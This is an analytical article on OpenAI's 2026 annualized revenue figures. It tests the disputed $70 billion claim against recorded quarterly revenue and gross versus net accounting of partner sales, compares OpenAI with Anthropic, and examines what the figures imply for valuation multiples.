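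On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an amended agreement that changed the Azure arrangement. Microsoft "will no longer pay a revenue share to OpenAI", according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. Microsoft's license still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the end of the revenue share as Microsoft's compensation for losing exclusivity.

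Most explanations of the $70 billion figure leave out this change. In October, Mills still wrote that OpenAI "records only its share of certain partner sales", although the April agreement had reduced that share to zero for new sales on Azure.

OpenAI has also begun to sell through AWS. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that it followed Anthropic in adopting the seller-of-record arrangement there. If so, OpenAI has a good case for recording AWS sales gross, and the $50 billion would already include those sales in full. OpenAI's share of AWS sales and how it accounts for them are not public.

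### The arithmetic of the gross-up

Let D be OpenAI's annualized revenue from its direct customers, P the annualized amount that customers spend on its models through partners, and s the share of P that OpenAI receives. Then:

- Net revenue = D + sP
- Gross revenue = D + P

Subtracting net revenue from gross revenue cancels out the direct revenue and leaves (1 − s)P. If that gap is $20 billion, then P = 20/(1 − s), in billions of dollars. With net revenue of $50 billion, D = 50 − sP.

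| OpenAI's share (s) | Partner sales (P) | OpenAI's part of partner sales (sP) | Direct revenue (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20.0 billion | $0 | $50.0 billion |
| 20% | $25.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $45.0 billion |
| 50% | $40.0 billion | $20.0 billion | $30.0 billion |
| 70% | $66.7 billion | $46.7 billion | $3.3 billion |

The larger OpenAI's share of partner sales, the larger those sales must be to explain the gap, because counting a sale in full adds only the part the partner keeps. A partner that takes only a small commission can't account for the gap, since OpenAI's direct revenue would have to be negative if its share were above about 71%. If OpenAI kept 80 cents of each dollar, for example, partners would need to sell $100 billion of its models a year, twice OpenAI's reported run rate.

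Using CNBC's figure of $68 billion instead of $70 billion reduces the gap to $18 billion. Partner sales would then be $22.5 billion if OpenAI received 20% of them, or $18 billion if it received nothing.

OpenAI has several partners, probably on different terms, so the total gap is the sum of (1 − s)P across all of them. A partner whose sales OpenAI counts in full adds nothing to the gap.

Only the 0% and 20% shares in the table have any support. The reports of a 20% share date from March and April, before the new agreement. Zero is the better assumption for September, although a source told The Information that OpenAI's August figure still included the former Azure revenue. No published report supports a 50% share with any partner. If counting partners' sales in full explains the gap between the two figures, those sales must therefore be $20 billion to $25 billion a year, nearly all through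 Azure unless OpenAI has another large reseller on similar terms.

### Were there $20 billion of partner sales?

The best evidence that this was possible comes from Albergotti's April article. A person familiar with the numbers told him that OpenAI would add up to $8 billion to its run rate if it counted partner sales in full. At a 20% share, that means up to $10 billion of partner sales, of which OpenAI was already counting up to $2 billion.

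OpenAI's own run rate doubled from $25 billion at the end of February to $50 billion at the end of September. If partner sales had also doubled, from $10 billion to $20 billion, and OpenAI no longer received any of that money, counting those sales in full would add exactly the $20 billion that separates the two figures. The gross-up explanation could therefore work, but only if the actual amount was close to the source's "up to" figure and Azure sales grew as fast as OpenAI's own revenue, even though OpenAI had just started selling through Azure's main rival.

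The growth rate that Mills reported in September also fits. It implied a figure of about $41 billion on 1 July, when the net run rate was about $30 billion. If both were right, the gross-up was already $11 billion in July, between $8 billion in April and $20 billion in September. But the figures would look much the same if somebody had applied the growth rate to the wrong base.

However, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the combined token-selling businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at "$10B+" of annualized revenue in late May. Amazon's Bedrock made up $5.5 billion of that, mostly from Claude. Unless the total was well above $10 billion, OpenAI's sales on Azure could not have reached $10 billion.

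The same report allows a rough estimate for Azure alone. It says that AI made up 27% of Azure's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and that more than 80% of this AI revenue came from renting out computing capacity. The rest of the AI revenue, including sales of OpenAI's models, was therefore at most 5.4% of Azure's revenue. Microsoft has said that Azure's revenue passed $75 billion in the year to June 2025. Assuming it had reached $100 billion a year by early 2026, sales of OpenAI's models through Azure were at most $5.4 billion a year.

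From that base, sales of OpenAI's models on Azure would have had to nearly quadruple in about six months to reach $20 billion, and there is no sign in the reporting of an extra $15 billion of annualized sales. Bedrock's revenue did rise by 170% in the first quarter alone, but it started from a much smaller base and had the year's most popular coding model to sell. Microsoft did have more reason to promote OpenAI's models after April, since it could keep everything customers paid.

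SemiAnalysis builds its figures from a model of the industry, and Albergotti's figure is one person's upper estimate, so neither is solid. Together they suggest that $20 billion of partner sales is possible but high. An investor who had only the spring figures could have come close to $70 billion. An $8 billion gross-up on $25 billion is 32%, and adding 32% to $50 billion gives $66 billion.

A principal records as revenue the amount it expects to be entitled to. Under the April agreement, OpenAI is no longer entitled to any part of Microsoft's Azure sales, so it couldn't record them as revenue even if it adopted Anthropic's method. Anthropic counts the whole $100 when AWS sells $100 of Claude, but it receives at least some of that money, and perhaps most of it. If the $70 billion figure included $20 billion of Azure sales on which OpenAI earned nothing, it measured worldwide customer spending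 on OpenAI's models. That total is useful for judging demand, but it wouldn't be OpenAI's revenue under any accounting policy.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on the same basis

The two run rates are easier to compare in other respects. According to The Decoder, OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, much as Anthropic does for usage. (This contradicts GMT8 Press, which had OpenAI multiplying by 12. The Decoder cites The Information and is the better source, so OpenAI's February figure was probably not 8% too low after all.)

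The table below shows both companies' annualized revenue, gross and net, in billions of dollars. Anthropic's net figures apply the 6% to 10% reduction that Axios reported. OpenAI's gross figures are upper limits. They add Albergotti's $8 billion to the net figure for April and 40% to later net figures, the proportion implied by the disputed September figure.

| 2026 | Anthropic, gross | Anthropic, net | OpenAI, net | OpenAI, gross (at most) |
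|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 30 | 27–28 | 25–30 | 33–38 |
| May | 47 | 42–44 | just over 30 | 42 |
| July to August | 65 | 59–61 | 40 | 56 |
| September | about 67 | 60–63 | 50 | 70 |

Anthropic's April figure comes from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI's April range lies between its February run rate and its May figure. The May comparison comes from the technology analyst Evans (2026), who pointed out at the time that Anthropic's number was gross and OpenAI's apparently net. The July to August row compares an Anthropic figure from July with an OpenAI figure from mid-August, and the later date slightly favors OpenAI.

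The nearest figure for Anthropic in September is its third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing Bloomberg, puts it at $16.8 billion. Multiplying by four gives $67 billion. Annualized revenue at the end of September was probably a little higher, but not by much, since Anthropic had already passed $65 billion in July.

In April, OpenAI led Anthropic on gross figures, but the two were too close to separate on net figures, so the choice of method could determine which company came out ahead. Albergotti reasonably concluded from the numbers he had that Anthropic had not quite overtaken OpenAI. By May, Anthropic led on both measures.

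Axios similarly concluded that accounting could explain only a small part of Anthropic's $25 billion lead in the summer, since Anthropic would still have been about $19 billion to $21 billion ahead if it had reported net revenue. Changing OpenAI's method instead makes a much bigger difference, because its partner kept a much larger cut. With the full 40% gross-up, OpenAI would have been only $9 billion behind.

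Recorded revenue avoids the problem of mismatched dates, because both companies use the same calendar quarters. Anthropic's S-1 shows revenue of $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.555 billion in the second (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Sacra's figures for OpenAI are $5.7 billion and $6.7 billion. OpenAI was ahead in the first quarter even though its method gives lower figures. In the second quarter, partner sales would have had to add 72% to OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's, but the disputed September figure implies that they add only 40%. The difference in accounting therefore doesn't change which company had more revenue in either quarter.

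In September, by contrast, OpenAI was $10 billion to $13 billion behind Anthropic on net figures. The $70 billion figure put it level or slightly ahead while it was trying to raise money from investors who were comparing the two companies. But that figure depends on counting Azure sales that no longer earned OpenAI anything. If OpenAI already records its AWS sales in full, Anthropic's method would leave OpenAI's run rate at about $50 billion, some $17 billion behind Anthropic's. Knowing what customers spent on OpenAI's models through Azure in September, and how much of its partner revenue OpenAI already records gross, would settle the question.

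## Check the figure against revenue already recorded

A run rate scales up a company's past sales, so it has to fit the revenue recorded for the same months. OpenAI recorded about $10 billion in revenue from July to September 2026. A September pace of $50 billion a year fits that total, but a pace of $70 billion would leave less for July and August together than OpenAI recorded in two average spring months. The $70 billion figure must therefore have measured something other than recorded revenue.

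### Why the two figures were so far apart in 2025

OpenAI ended 2025 with annualized revenue of $21.4 billion. It recorded $13.07 billion in revenue for the year, according to the business news site Quartz, which cites audited documents. Anthropic ended the year with annualized revenue of about $9 billion and recorded nearly $4.6 billion. Recorded revenue was therefore 61% of year-end annualized revenue at OpenAI and 51% at Anthropic.

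Growth alone can produce gaps of this size, because the accounts include the early months of the year, when revenue was lower. If December's revenue is m and revenue grows by a fraction g each month, the year's revenue is m × (1 + 1/(1+g) + 1/(1+g)² + … + 1/(1+g)¹¹). Dividing that by December's run rate, 12m, gives the year's revenue as a share of the run rate.

| Monthly growth | Year's recorded revenue as a share of the December run rate |
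|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 78% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 15% | 52% |
| 20% | 44% |

OpenAI's 61% corresponds to growth of about 10.6% a month, and Anthropic's 51% to about 15.5%.

We can check the first of these against Sarah Friar's published figure of $6 billion in annual recurring revenue for 2024. Steady growth from $6 billion at the end of 2024 to $21.4 billion a year later would mean growth of 11.2% a month, and revenue for 2025 would have been $12.8 billion. The accounts showed 2% more. A small excess is unsurprising because the accounts include revenue from Microsoft, which OpenAI left out of its run rate in mid-2025.

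The same method would have exposed an inflated figure. If OpenAI had claimed a run rate of $30 billion at the end of 2025 but recorded only $13 billion in revenue for the year, its run rate would have had to start the year at about $3 billion and grow by nearly 21% a month. That starting point is half the run rate Friar gave for 2024.

News reports often treat the run rate as money received. When Friar published her figures in January 2026, Constellation Research's *OpenAI’s 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise* correctly described the $20 billion as annual recurring revenue, but the headline of Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* said that revenue had tripled to $20 billion, about $7 billion more than OpenAI recorded. Quartz made the same mistake about Anthropic, writing that it brought in approximately $10 billion "during all of 2025". Compared with OpenAI's $13.07 billion,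 that figure makes Anthropic look three quarters of OpenAI's size, when its recorded revenue was about a third of OpenAI's.

### Three months that add up to $10 billion

OpenAI gave investors its third-quarter results on 10 November 2026. Revenue was $10 billion, up almost 50% from $6.7 billion in the second quarter and almost three times the figure for a year earlier, according to reports collected in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). These figures were leaked, and nobody outside the company has seen the full accounts. But The Information and Bloomberg both reported them, citing people familiar with the matter, and they are consistent with what is known of 2025. The steady growth path described above gives about $3.5 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and $10 billion is 2.9 times that.

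A September run rate can be tested against the quarter's revenue of $10 billion. Dividing the run rate by 12 gives September's revenue, S, in billions of dollars. If revenue grew by the same percentage from July to August as from August to September, and x is each month's revenue divided by the next month's, then S × (1 + x + x²) = 10. For a run rate of $50 billion, S is 4.17 and x is 0.78. For $70 billion, S is 5.83 and x is 0.48.

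| September run rate | July | August | September | Monthly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $2.6 billion | $3.3 billion | $4.2 billion | 27% |
| $70 billion | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $5.8 billion | 107% |

OpenAI took in an average of $2.2 billion a month in the second quarter. If annualized revenue is $50 billion, July revenue works out to somewhat above that average, as expected for a growing company. The $70 billion figure would put July 39% below the average, so sales would have had to fall by more than a third at the start of the summer and then quadruple.

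There is no sign of such a collapse, and Friar described July as a good month. She told employees that month that annualized recurring revenue had already exceeded the total for the second quarter, "and Q2 was no slouch", according to Quartz, citing CNBC. She probably meant that OpenAI had added more annualized revenue in July than in the entire second quarter, since a year of sales at any recent pace would exceed three months of sales.

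The conclusion holds even if growth wasn't steady. If September brought in $5.8 billion, July and August together brought in $4.2 billion. That averages $2.1 billion a month, which is below the second quarter's monthly average regardless of how the revenue was split between July and August.

Anthropic's run rate is also consistent with its recorded revenue. It recorded $16.96 billion in the third quarter, and its run rate at the end of July was $65 billion, which implies $5.4 billion for that month. To reach the quarterly total, revenue had to grow only 4% a month in August and September, ending at an annualized pace of about $71 billion. That is far slower than in the spring, but Anthropic's quarterly growth had also slowed, from 144% to 47%. The disputed $70 billion figure would therefore have put OpenAI almost level with Anthropic.

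### How far the assumptions could bend the result

The test treats the run rate as September's revenue times 12, but OpenAI may calculate it differently. The company declined to tell Fortune its method, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

The $70 billion figure is easiest to defend if it was OpenAI's annualized pace on 30 September alone, after smooth daily growth throughout the quarter. Even then, for the quarter to total $10 billion, the pace on 1 July would have been about $20 billion a year. Second-quarter revenue averaged an annual pace of $26.8 billion, so revenue would have had to fall sharply at the start of July. With a one-day pace of $50 billion on 30 September, the 1 July pace would have been about $31 billion, which is close to the figures reported for early July.

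Subscriptions cause a different problem, because OpenAI reportedly counts the subscriptions in force and adds a projection of usage. A customer who takes out a $20 monthly plan on 25 September immediately adds $240 to annualized revenue. Under accounting rules, OpenAI records that $20 as revenue over the following month, so only about $4 counts toward September. When the number of subscribers is rising, the monthly value of the subscriptions in force is therefore higher than the subscription revenue recorded for that month.

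This effect is too small to explain the $70 billion figure. If subscriptions grew by 27% during September, their value at the end of the month would be about 12% above the month's average. Even if OpenAI sold only subscriptions, the effect would add about 12% to the $50 billion, and reaching $70 billion takes a 40% increase.

The $10 billion is also rounded. If the true total was $10.4 billion, a $70 billion pace in September would mean that July and August averaged $2.3 billion, barely more than the spring months, and that September revenue was two and a half times that average.

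Given these effects, $50 billion may itself have been somewhat too high. OpenAI's run rates had exceeded the revenue in its accounts before. The figure circulating in May, just over $30 billion, was at least 12% above the second quarter's average pace. Growth within the quarter could explain some of that difference, but not all of it, since June's sales would then have been higher still. One possible cause is the former Azure income, which August's $40 billion still included, according to Dina. OpenAI was no longer owed that money, so its accounts for August could not include it.

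### Did someone multiply August's $40 billion by 1.7?

Recorded revenue shows that OpenAI wasn't earning $70 billion a year in September, but it doesn't show where that figure came from. Most of the sources who spoke to reporters described a gross-up. The Chinese analyst Pei Pei says instead that the market applied the 70% growth rate to August's $40 billion, which gives $68 billion.

If Pei Pei is right, the error is applying the 70% growth from the wrong starting date. That growth is counted from the start of July, and much of it had already happened by mid-August, so multiplying August's figure by 1.7 counts that part twice.

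The accounts give a starting figure that doesn't depend on August's $40 billion. OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, or about 5.5% a month. At that rate, June brought in about $2.35 billion, a run rate of $28 billion. Growth of 70% would raise that to $48 billion, which matches the "almost $50 billion" from Reuters' source. If revenue climbed steadily to that level, it was $2.8 billion in July, $3.4 billion in August and $4.0 billion in September, totaling $10.2 billion. The growth rate, the run rate and the quarter's revenue therefore agree to within a few percent.

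OpenAI's presentation to investors gave a slightly higher growth rate for the quarter, with the run rate up 77% overall and 107% for the enterprise business, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (凤凰网, *OpenAI，营收不及预期*, 2026). Growth of 77% from $28 billion gives about $50 billion.

鲍's *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差* reports the same two percentages but calls them year-on-year growth. That can't be right, because third-quarter revenue had nearly tripled in a year. The 77% isn't growth in quarterly revenue either, since that was almost 50%. Quarterly growth compares an average month in spring with an average month in summer, while run-rate growth compares June with September and so reflects more of an acceleration late in the quarter.

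鲍 also writes that the documents put annualized revenue at about $30 billion at the end of July, and that earlier reports of about $40 billion were wrong. The date may be another slip, since $30 billion also fits the end of June. But July's revenue of $2.6 billion in the table above works out to $31 billion a year, and August's $3.3 billion to $39 billion. Both figures could therefore be right, with OpenAI at $30 billion for July and close to $40 billion by the middle of August.

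The September report by Mills is harder to reconcile with the accounts. It implied annualized revenue of about $41 billion at the beginning of July, or $3.4 billion in June. June alone would then account for half of the second quarter's revenue, leaving about $1.6 billion each for April and May, less than OpenAI's monthly average in the first quarter. So the starting figure was not OpenAI's recorded revenue either. Either someone had grossed up both the starting and ending figures, or the starting figure had never been measured.

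The growth rates in that report point toward Pei Pei's explanation. Mills gave more than 70% for the company and more than 100% for sales to businesses. OpenAI's presentation gave 77% and 107%, alongside a run rate of about $50 billion. The percentages in September's report therefore appear to come from OpenAI's own method, while the dollar figure does not. If investors had grossed up the revenue for both dates, the growth rate would have stayed the same only if partners' sales had grown about as fast as OpenAI's. More simply, an investor may have heard a growth rate and estimated the dollar figure. This also fits The Information's report that a single investor made an estimate after Friar gave the 70%.

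The testimony supports the gross-up account. The FT, Reuters, CNBC and Axios all heard about a comparison with Anthropic, and Mills reported it while correcting her own story. If Pei Pei is entirely right, those sources must have been mistaken or covering for someone's error. The match with $68 billion is also weaker evidence than it looks, because grossing up $50 billion by 36% gives the same number.

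On the arithmetic alone, Pei Pei's account is simpler because it requires only one wrong starting date, while the gross-up requires about $20 billion of partner sales that no outlet has documented. An investor's worksheet would settle the matter, since it would include an estimate of those sales if the figure had been grossed up.

### Two flat months

In the reports that followed, OpenAI never publicly withdrew the $70 billion figure. The headline of 李's article, *OpenAI澄清年化营收*, describes OpenAI as clarifying its revenue on 9 October, but the article attributes the figures to people familiar with the matter, and OpenAI had declined to comment. The closest OpenAI came to a correction was on the 10 November investor call, where Friar was among the speakers. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI told investors it had ended September with roughly $50 billion in annualized revenue.

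By then growth had apparently stopped. The Wall Street Journal reported on 3 December that OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November. Neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending as much as the company had hoped. In *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, 박 (2026) points out that only one of the newspaper's sources reported the 20% shortfall against OpenAI's internal outlook.

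That source's figure is believable because it agrees with the forecast OpenAI reportedly gave investors in October. If $50 billion was 20% below what OpenAI expected, it had expected $62.5 billion. Steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September to the forecast $70 billion at the end of December would reach $62.6 billion at the end of November. To meet the forecast after two flat months, OpenAI would have to grow by 40% in December alone.

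TickerTrends' estimate of nearly flat revenue supports the Journal's report. TickerTrends sells such estimates and works from outside the company, so its figures are weaker evidence than OpenAI's accounts would be. They are still a useful check on the report, unless TickerTrends adjusted its model to fit the published run rates.

The explanation for the slowdown is less convincing than the number. The Journal's sources largely blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model on 17 November, so it can't have held back sales in October or the first half of November. The suspended release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, may have mattered more. 鲍 reported on 9 October that OpenAI had suspended it because it fell short of the company's safety standards, which may have left OpenAI with less to offer new customers that month. Price cuts may also have contributed. Bloomberg credited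 "aggressive price cuts" with part of the third quarter's growth, but a price cut can attract customers once and then reduce what OpenAI earns from each unit of use.

A billing error may have lowered November's figure slightly. Tibo Sottiaux, a product leader at OpenAI, wrote on 25 November that the company had mistakenly discounted GPT-6.2 usage for most users since the model's launch, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, which republishes a TechCrunch article. After the correction, subscribers would reach their usage limits 40% faster on Astra, the larger version of the model, and 25% faster on Sol, the smaller one. During the discount, some subscribers presumably didn't need to buy extra credits or a more expensive plan. Because the discount lasted only about eight days, it could affect a run rate that OpenAI projected from the last week or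 two of November, but it can't explain October's figure.

OpenAI did not directly address the flat months in its reply. A spokesperson told Forlini that OpenAI was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business" and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. The doubling and the Journal's report can both be true, since the third quarter ended just before the flat period began. The spokesperson also cited advertising and cybersecurity products as sources of growth.

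Friar's remarks in early December, which EconoTimes reported, were also about advertising. Based on the run rates OpenAI has given for its ads, advertising probably added between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to the company's annualized revenue in October and November. The total probably rose too, but by too little to change the rounded figure of "about $50 billion". If it had stayed at exactly $50 billion, OpenAI's other revenue would have fallen by as much as advertising added.

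Fourth-quarter revenue will be the next check on the $50 billion figure, but it could easily be misread. If OpenAI's annualized revenue stays at $50 billion from October to December, the company will record $12.5 billion for the quarter, 25% more than in the third. That could be reported as rapid growth even though monthly sales were flat throughout the quarter. Steady growth toward $70 billion would instead produce about $15.7 billion. A total well below $12.5 billion would mean that sales fell after September or that the $50 billion figure was too high.

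## Work out what the figure implies for the company's value

Investors often price a fast-growing company at a multiple of its revenue, which magnifies any error in the revenue figure. In October 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which is 28 times annualized revenue of $50 billion but 20 times $70 billion. How much this difference should matter to an investor depends on whether the extra $20 billion was money OpenAI would have received or only another way of presenting the same business.

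### How a revenue multiple works

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its revenue or annualized revenue. A company valued at $300 million with annualized revenue of $10 million has a multiple of 30. Investors also use multiples to price a company, by multiplying its revenue by the multiple that buyers paid for a similar company.

Multiplying revenue by a multiple means that if the revenue figure is 40% too high, the valuation is also 40% too high. At OpenAI's March multiple of 34, each $1 billion of annualized revenue added $34 billion to the valuation. The company's annualized revenue was reportedly $5 billion higher in its best week in February than in its ordinary weeks, a difference that would have added $170 billion to the valuation.

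The multiple has to account for what the revenue figure omits, mainly future growth and profit. If a mature company keeps 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, and investors pay 20 times its yearly profit, it is worth five times its revenue. On those terms OpenAI would need revenue of $280 billion a year to be worth $1.4 trillion. That is 5.6 times its September pace, or four times the $70 billion figure. Its investors must be hoping for more than this, since it would only get them their money back.

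The technology blog Daring Fireball compared OpenAI's March valuation with those of listed companies in *OpenAI Announces $122 Billion Additional ‘Committed Capital’*. Walmart, with a market value of $980 billion, made a profit of $22 billion in 2025, and Berkshire Hathaway, worth slightly more than $1 trillion, made $67 billion, while OpenAI was losing money. According to the blog, a price-to-profit ratio is of little use for a company growing this fast, but OpenAI is unlikely ever to earn enough to justify its valuation.

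### OpenAI's multiples in 2026

| 2026 | Valuation | Status | New money | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $852 billion | Closed | $122 billion | $25 billion | 34 |
| October | $1.4 trillion | Sought | About $30 billion | $50 billion | 28 |
| October, on the disputed figure | $1.4 trillion | Sought | About $30 billion | $70 billion | 20 |
| December | $1.25 trillion | Round not yet filled | $20 billion | $50 billion | 25 |

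Only the March price comes from a completed deal. OpenAI's announcement, which Daring Fireball quotes, gave a "post money" valuation of $852 billion, meaning it included the $122 billion investors were putting in. The investors therefore valued the existing business at $730 billion, or 29 times its annualized revenue. OpenAI also called the $122 billion "committed capital", so investors had promised the money but had not necessarily paid all of it.

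The October price was a target. Hürriyet Daily News, citing the FT, wrote that the talks "could value" OpenAI at roughly $1.4 trillion, and 鲍 adds that the company reportedly wanted to raise about $30 billion on terms not yet final. Neither specifies whether the valuation included the new money, but this makes little difference because $30 billion is only 2% of the price.

By December, OpenAI had lowered both the valuation and the amount it was seeking. 박, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives $1.25 trillion as the company's valuation in its latest fundraising. But Forlini, citing the FT, reported on 4 December that OpenAI was struggling to raise the $20 billion it was seeking. Until investors commit the money, $1.25 trillion is only the valuation OpenAI is asking for, and it may not get it.

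Between March and October the price rose 64% while annualized revenue doubled, so the multiple fell from 34 to 28. Multiples usually fall as a company grows, because less of its growth is still to come. With the disputed $70 billion figure, the multiple would have fallen to 20, making the October round look almost 30% cheaper per dollar of revenue than it was. An investor willing to pay 20 times revenue would offer $1.4 trillion if revenue were $70 billion, but only $1 trillion if it were $50 billion.

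Anyone who distrusts run rates can use recorded revenue instead. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, multiplied by four, is $40 billion. The October price is then 35 times revenue, and the December price is 31 times.

### Why counting partners' sales should not change the price

Suppose the $70 billion figure is higher than the $50 billion figure only because it includes partners' sales in full. Revenue and costs would both be $20 billion higher, but OpenAI would have no more cash, so a buyer would have no reason to pay more for it.

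The table uses invented costs. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of providing the service, such as running the models. Despite the name, a company can calculate it under either gross or net reporting.

| Billions of dollars a year | Net reporting | Gross reporting, partners' cut in direct costs | Gross reporting, partners' cut in marketing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 50 | 70 | 70 |
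| Direct costs | 25 | 45 | 25 |
| Gross profit | 25 | 25 | 45 |
| Gross profit as a share of revenue | 50% | 36% | 64% |
| Sales and marketing | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Left after both kinds of cost | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If the partners' share is counted as a direct cost, gross profit is $25 billion under both methods, which is 50% of $50 billion in revenue and 36% of $70 billion. A price of $1.4 trillion is 56 times gross profit either way. The revenue multiple falls from 28 to 20 only because each dollar of the larger revenue figure contains less profit, and an investor who notices this will pay less per dollar of revenue.

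The last column follows Anthropic's reported practice of recording its cloud partners' shares as sales and marketing costs. On the same sales, gross profit rises to $45 billion, which looks better than under net reporting, but the company still has $15 billion left after subtracting the partners' shares. Comparing two labs' gross margins can therefore mislead even an investor who knows that one of them reports gross. Operating profit, which is what remains after all operating costs, is a safer comparison.

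Gross reporting makes a loss look smaller relative to revenue. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion, or 109% of its revenue, according to documents that the Wall Street Journal saw and Dina summarized. If OpenAI added $5 billion of partner sales to both revenue and costs for that quarter, the loss would still be $10.9 billion, but it would be 73% of revenue.

### When the correction does matter

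A buyer who takes $70 billion to be OpenAI's own revenue can overpay for a stake. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, or 20 times $70 billion, $1 billion buys about 0.07% of the company. If the buyer is willing to pay only 20 times net revenue, which is $50 billion, the company is worth $1 trillion to that buyer and the stake is worth $714 million.

Shareholders of Oracle or Nvidia, who had only the press reports, could reasonably have compared $70 billion with the mid-August figure of $40 billion and concluded that OpenAI had added $30 billion in annualized revenue in six weeks, when it had added about $10 billion. Most of the people negotiating the October round probably did not make this mistake, because investors who received OpenAI's documents could see the $50 billion figure.

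The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's forecast that annualized revenue would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. An investor who accepted a $1.4 trillion valuation in October may have been paying 20 times the revenue expected in December. Revenue then stayed flat for two months. If it is still $50 billion at the end of the year, the same multiple gives a valuation of $1 trillion. In this case, the $20 billion gap would come from revenue falling short of the forecast, not from a difference in accounting.

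Investors also run into problems when they apply a rival's multiple to revenue counted on a different basis. Anthropic, the obvious rival to use, raised $81 billion in its November listing at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, slightly less than expected, according to Landymore. Its recorded third-quarter revenue suggests an annualized pace of about $71 billion at the end of September. The valuation is about 21 times that figure, or about 23 times if Anthropic's revenue is restated on a net basis.

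| Anthropic's multiple at its listing | OpenAI revenue it is applied to | Value of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Gross, 21 times | Disputed gross figure, $70 billion | $1.48 trillion |
| Gross, 21 times | Net figure, $50 billion | $1.06 trillion |
| Net, 23 times | Net figure, $50 billion | $1.15 trillion |

The middle row mixes the two methods and undervalues OpenAI by some $90 billion compared with the last row, so an investor had a legitimate reason to want OpenAI's revenue on Anthropic's basis. The first row uses gross revenue for both companies, but it also has a problem. OpenAI would keep a much smaller share of its partners' sales than Anthropic does, so a dollar of its gross revenue is worth less. The last row, which compares net revenue, is the fairest of the three and gives a price $100 billion below OpenAI's December target.

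That conclusion held only at Anthropic's listing price. On 4 December Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above that price, Forlini reported, which values the company at almost $2.2 trillion, or 31 times its annualized revenue in September. The multiple of its current revenue is lower if sales have grown since. Restating the September multiple on a net basis and applying it to OpenAI's $50 billion gives nearly $1.7 trillion. In October, however, the independent research firm New Constructs estimated that Anthropic was worth only about $150 billion, according to 鲍. At that multiple, about two, OpenAI would be worth some $100 billion. The choice of multiple can therefore change OpenAI's estimated value by far more than the $400 billion that came from the revenue figure.

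### What revenue leaves out

OpenAI's losses are still growing in dollars but shrinking relative to its sales. The adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, but fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. Revenue grew by $3.3 billion and costs by $4.1 billion, so each additional dollar of sales came with about $1.24 of additional costs.

"Adjusted" means OpenAI left out some costs, but it has not published which ones. Companies commonly exclude shares given to employees, which use no cash but reduce existing shareholders' stake, and costs they consider exceptional. Landymore gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the quarter, without calling it adjusted. If both numbers are right and cover the same months, the adjustments removed $2.6 billion, about a fifth of the loss.

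Adjustments can turn a loss into a profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but its adjusted operating margin was 15%, Dina reported. On revenue of $16.96 billion, that is an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, so Anthropic excluded roughly $3.1 billion in costs. By either measure, Anthropic was close to breaking even, while OpenAI spent more than twice its revenue. OpenAI shouldn't have the same revenue multiple as Anthropic unless investors expect it to grow much faster or greatly improve its margins.

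OpenAI expects its spending to exceed the cash it takes in by $45 billion in 2026, more than it had planned, according to a report by The Information that Forlini cites. A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. At the 2026 rate, this would last almost three years, and the $20 billion OpenAI is trying to raise would last a little over five months. Some investors subtract cash before calculating a multiple, because a buyer acquires the cash along with the business. This lowers OpenAI's December multiple from 25 to about 22.

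OpenAI's commitments are much larger than its cash. According to 박, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing capacity by the end of the decade. Spread evenly from 2027 to 2030, that would be nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current annualized revenue, but the payments probably start lower and rise as data centers open. The contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the spending OpenAI could cancel or postpone.

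OpenAI also seems to expect larger losses than it used to. In the spring, Daring Fireball compared a Deutsche Bank projection of $143 billion in losses from 2024 to 2029 with OpenAI's own figure of $111 billion. By October, 鲍 was reporting that OpenAI expected to lose about $280 billion in total by 2030. Part of the increase comes from including another year. Shortly before that report, though, Friar had said the company was well capitalized.

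The run rate also matters to other companies' shareholders because of these commitments. Oracle signed a $300 billion data-center deal with OpenAI in 2025, according to *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*, from the personal finance publisher Kiplinger. Oracle will receive that money only if OpenAI can keep paying, from sales or from investors.

### How share prices moved

The table shows how shares moved after the FT's 8 October report and the Wall Street Journal's 3 December report, which affected US trading the next day. CoreWeave rents out computing capacity for AI, and SoftBank is a Japanese investment group that owns part of OpenAI.

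| | After the October report | After the December report |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Down 2.9% | Down 7.8% |
| Oracle | Down 5.5% | Down 9.5% |
| CoreWeave | Down 8% | Down 12.2% |
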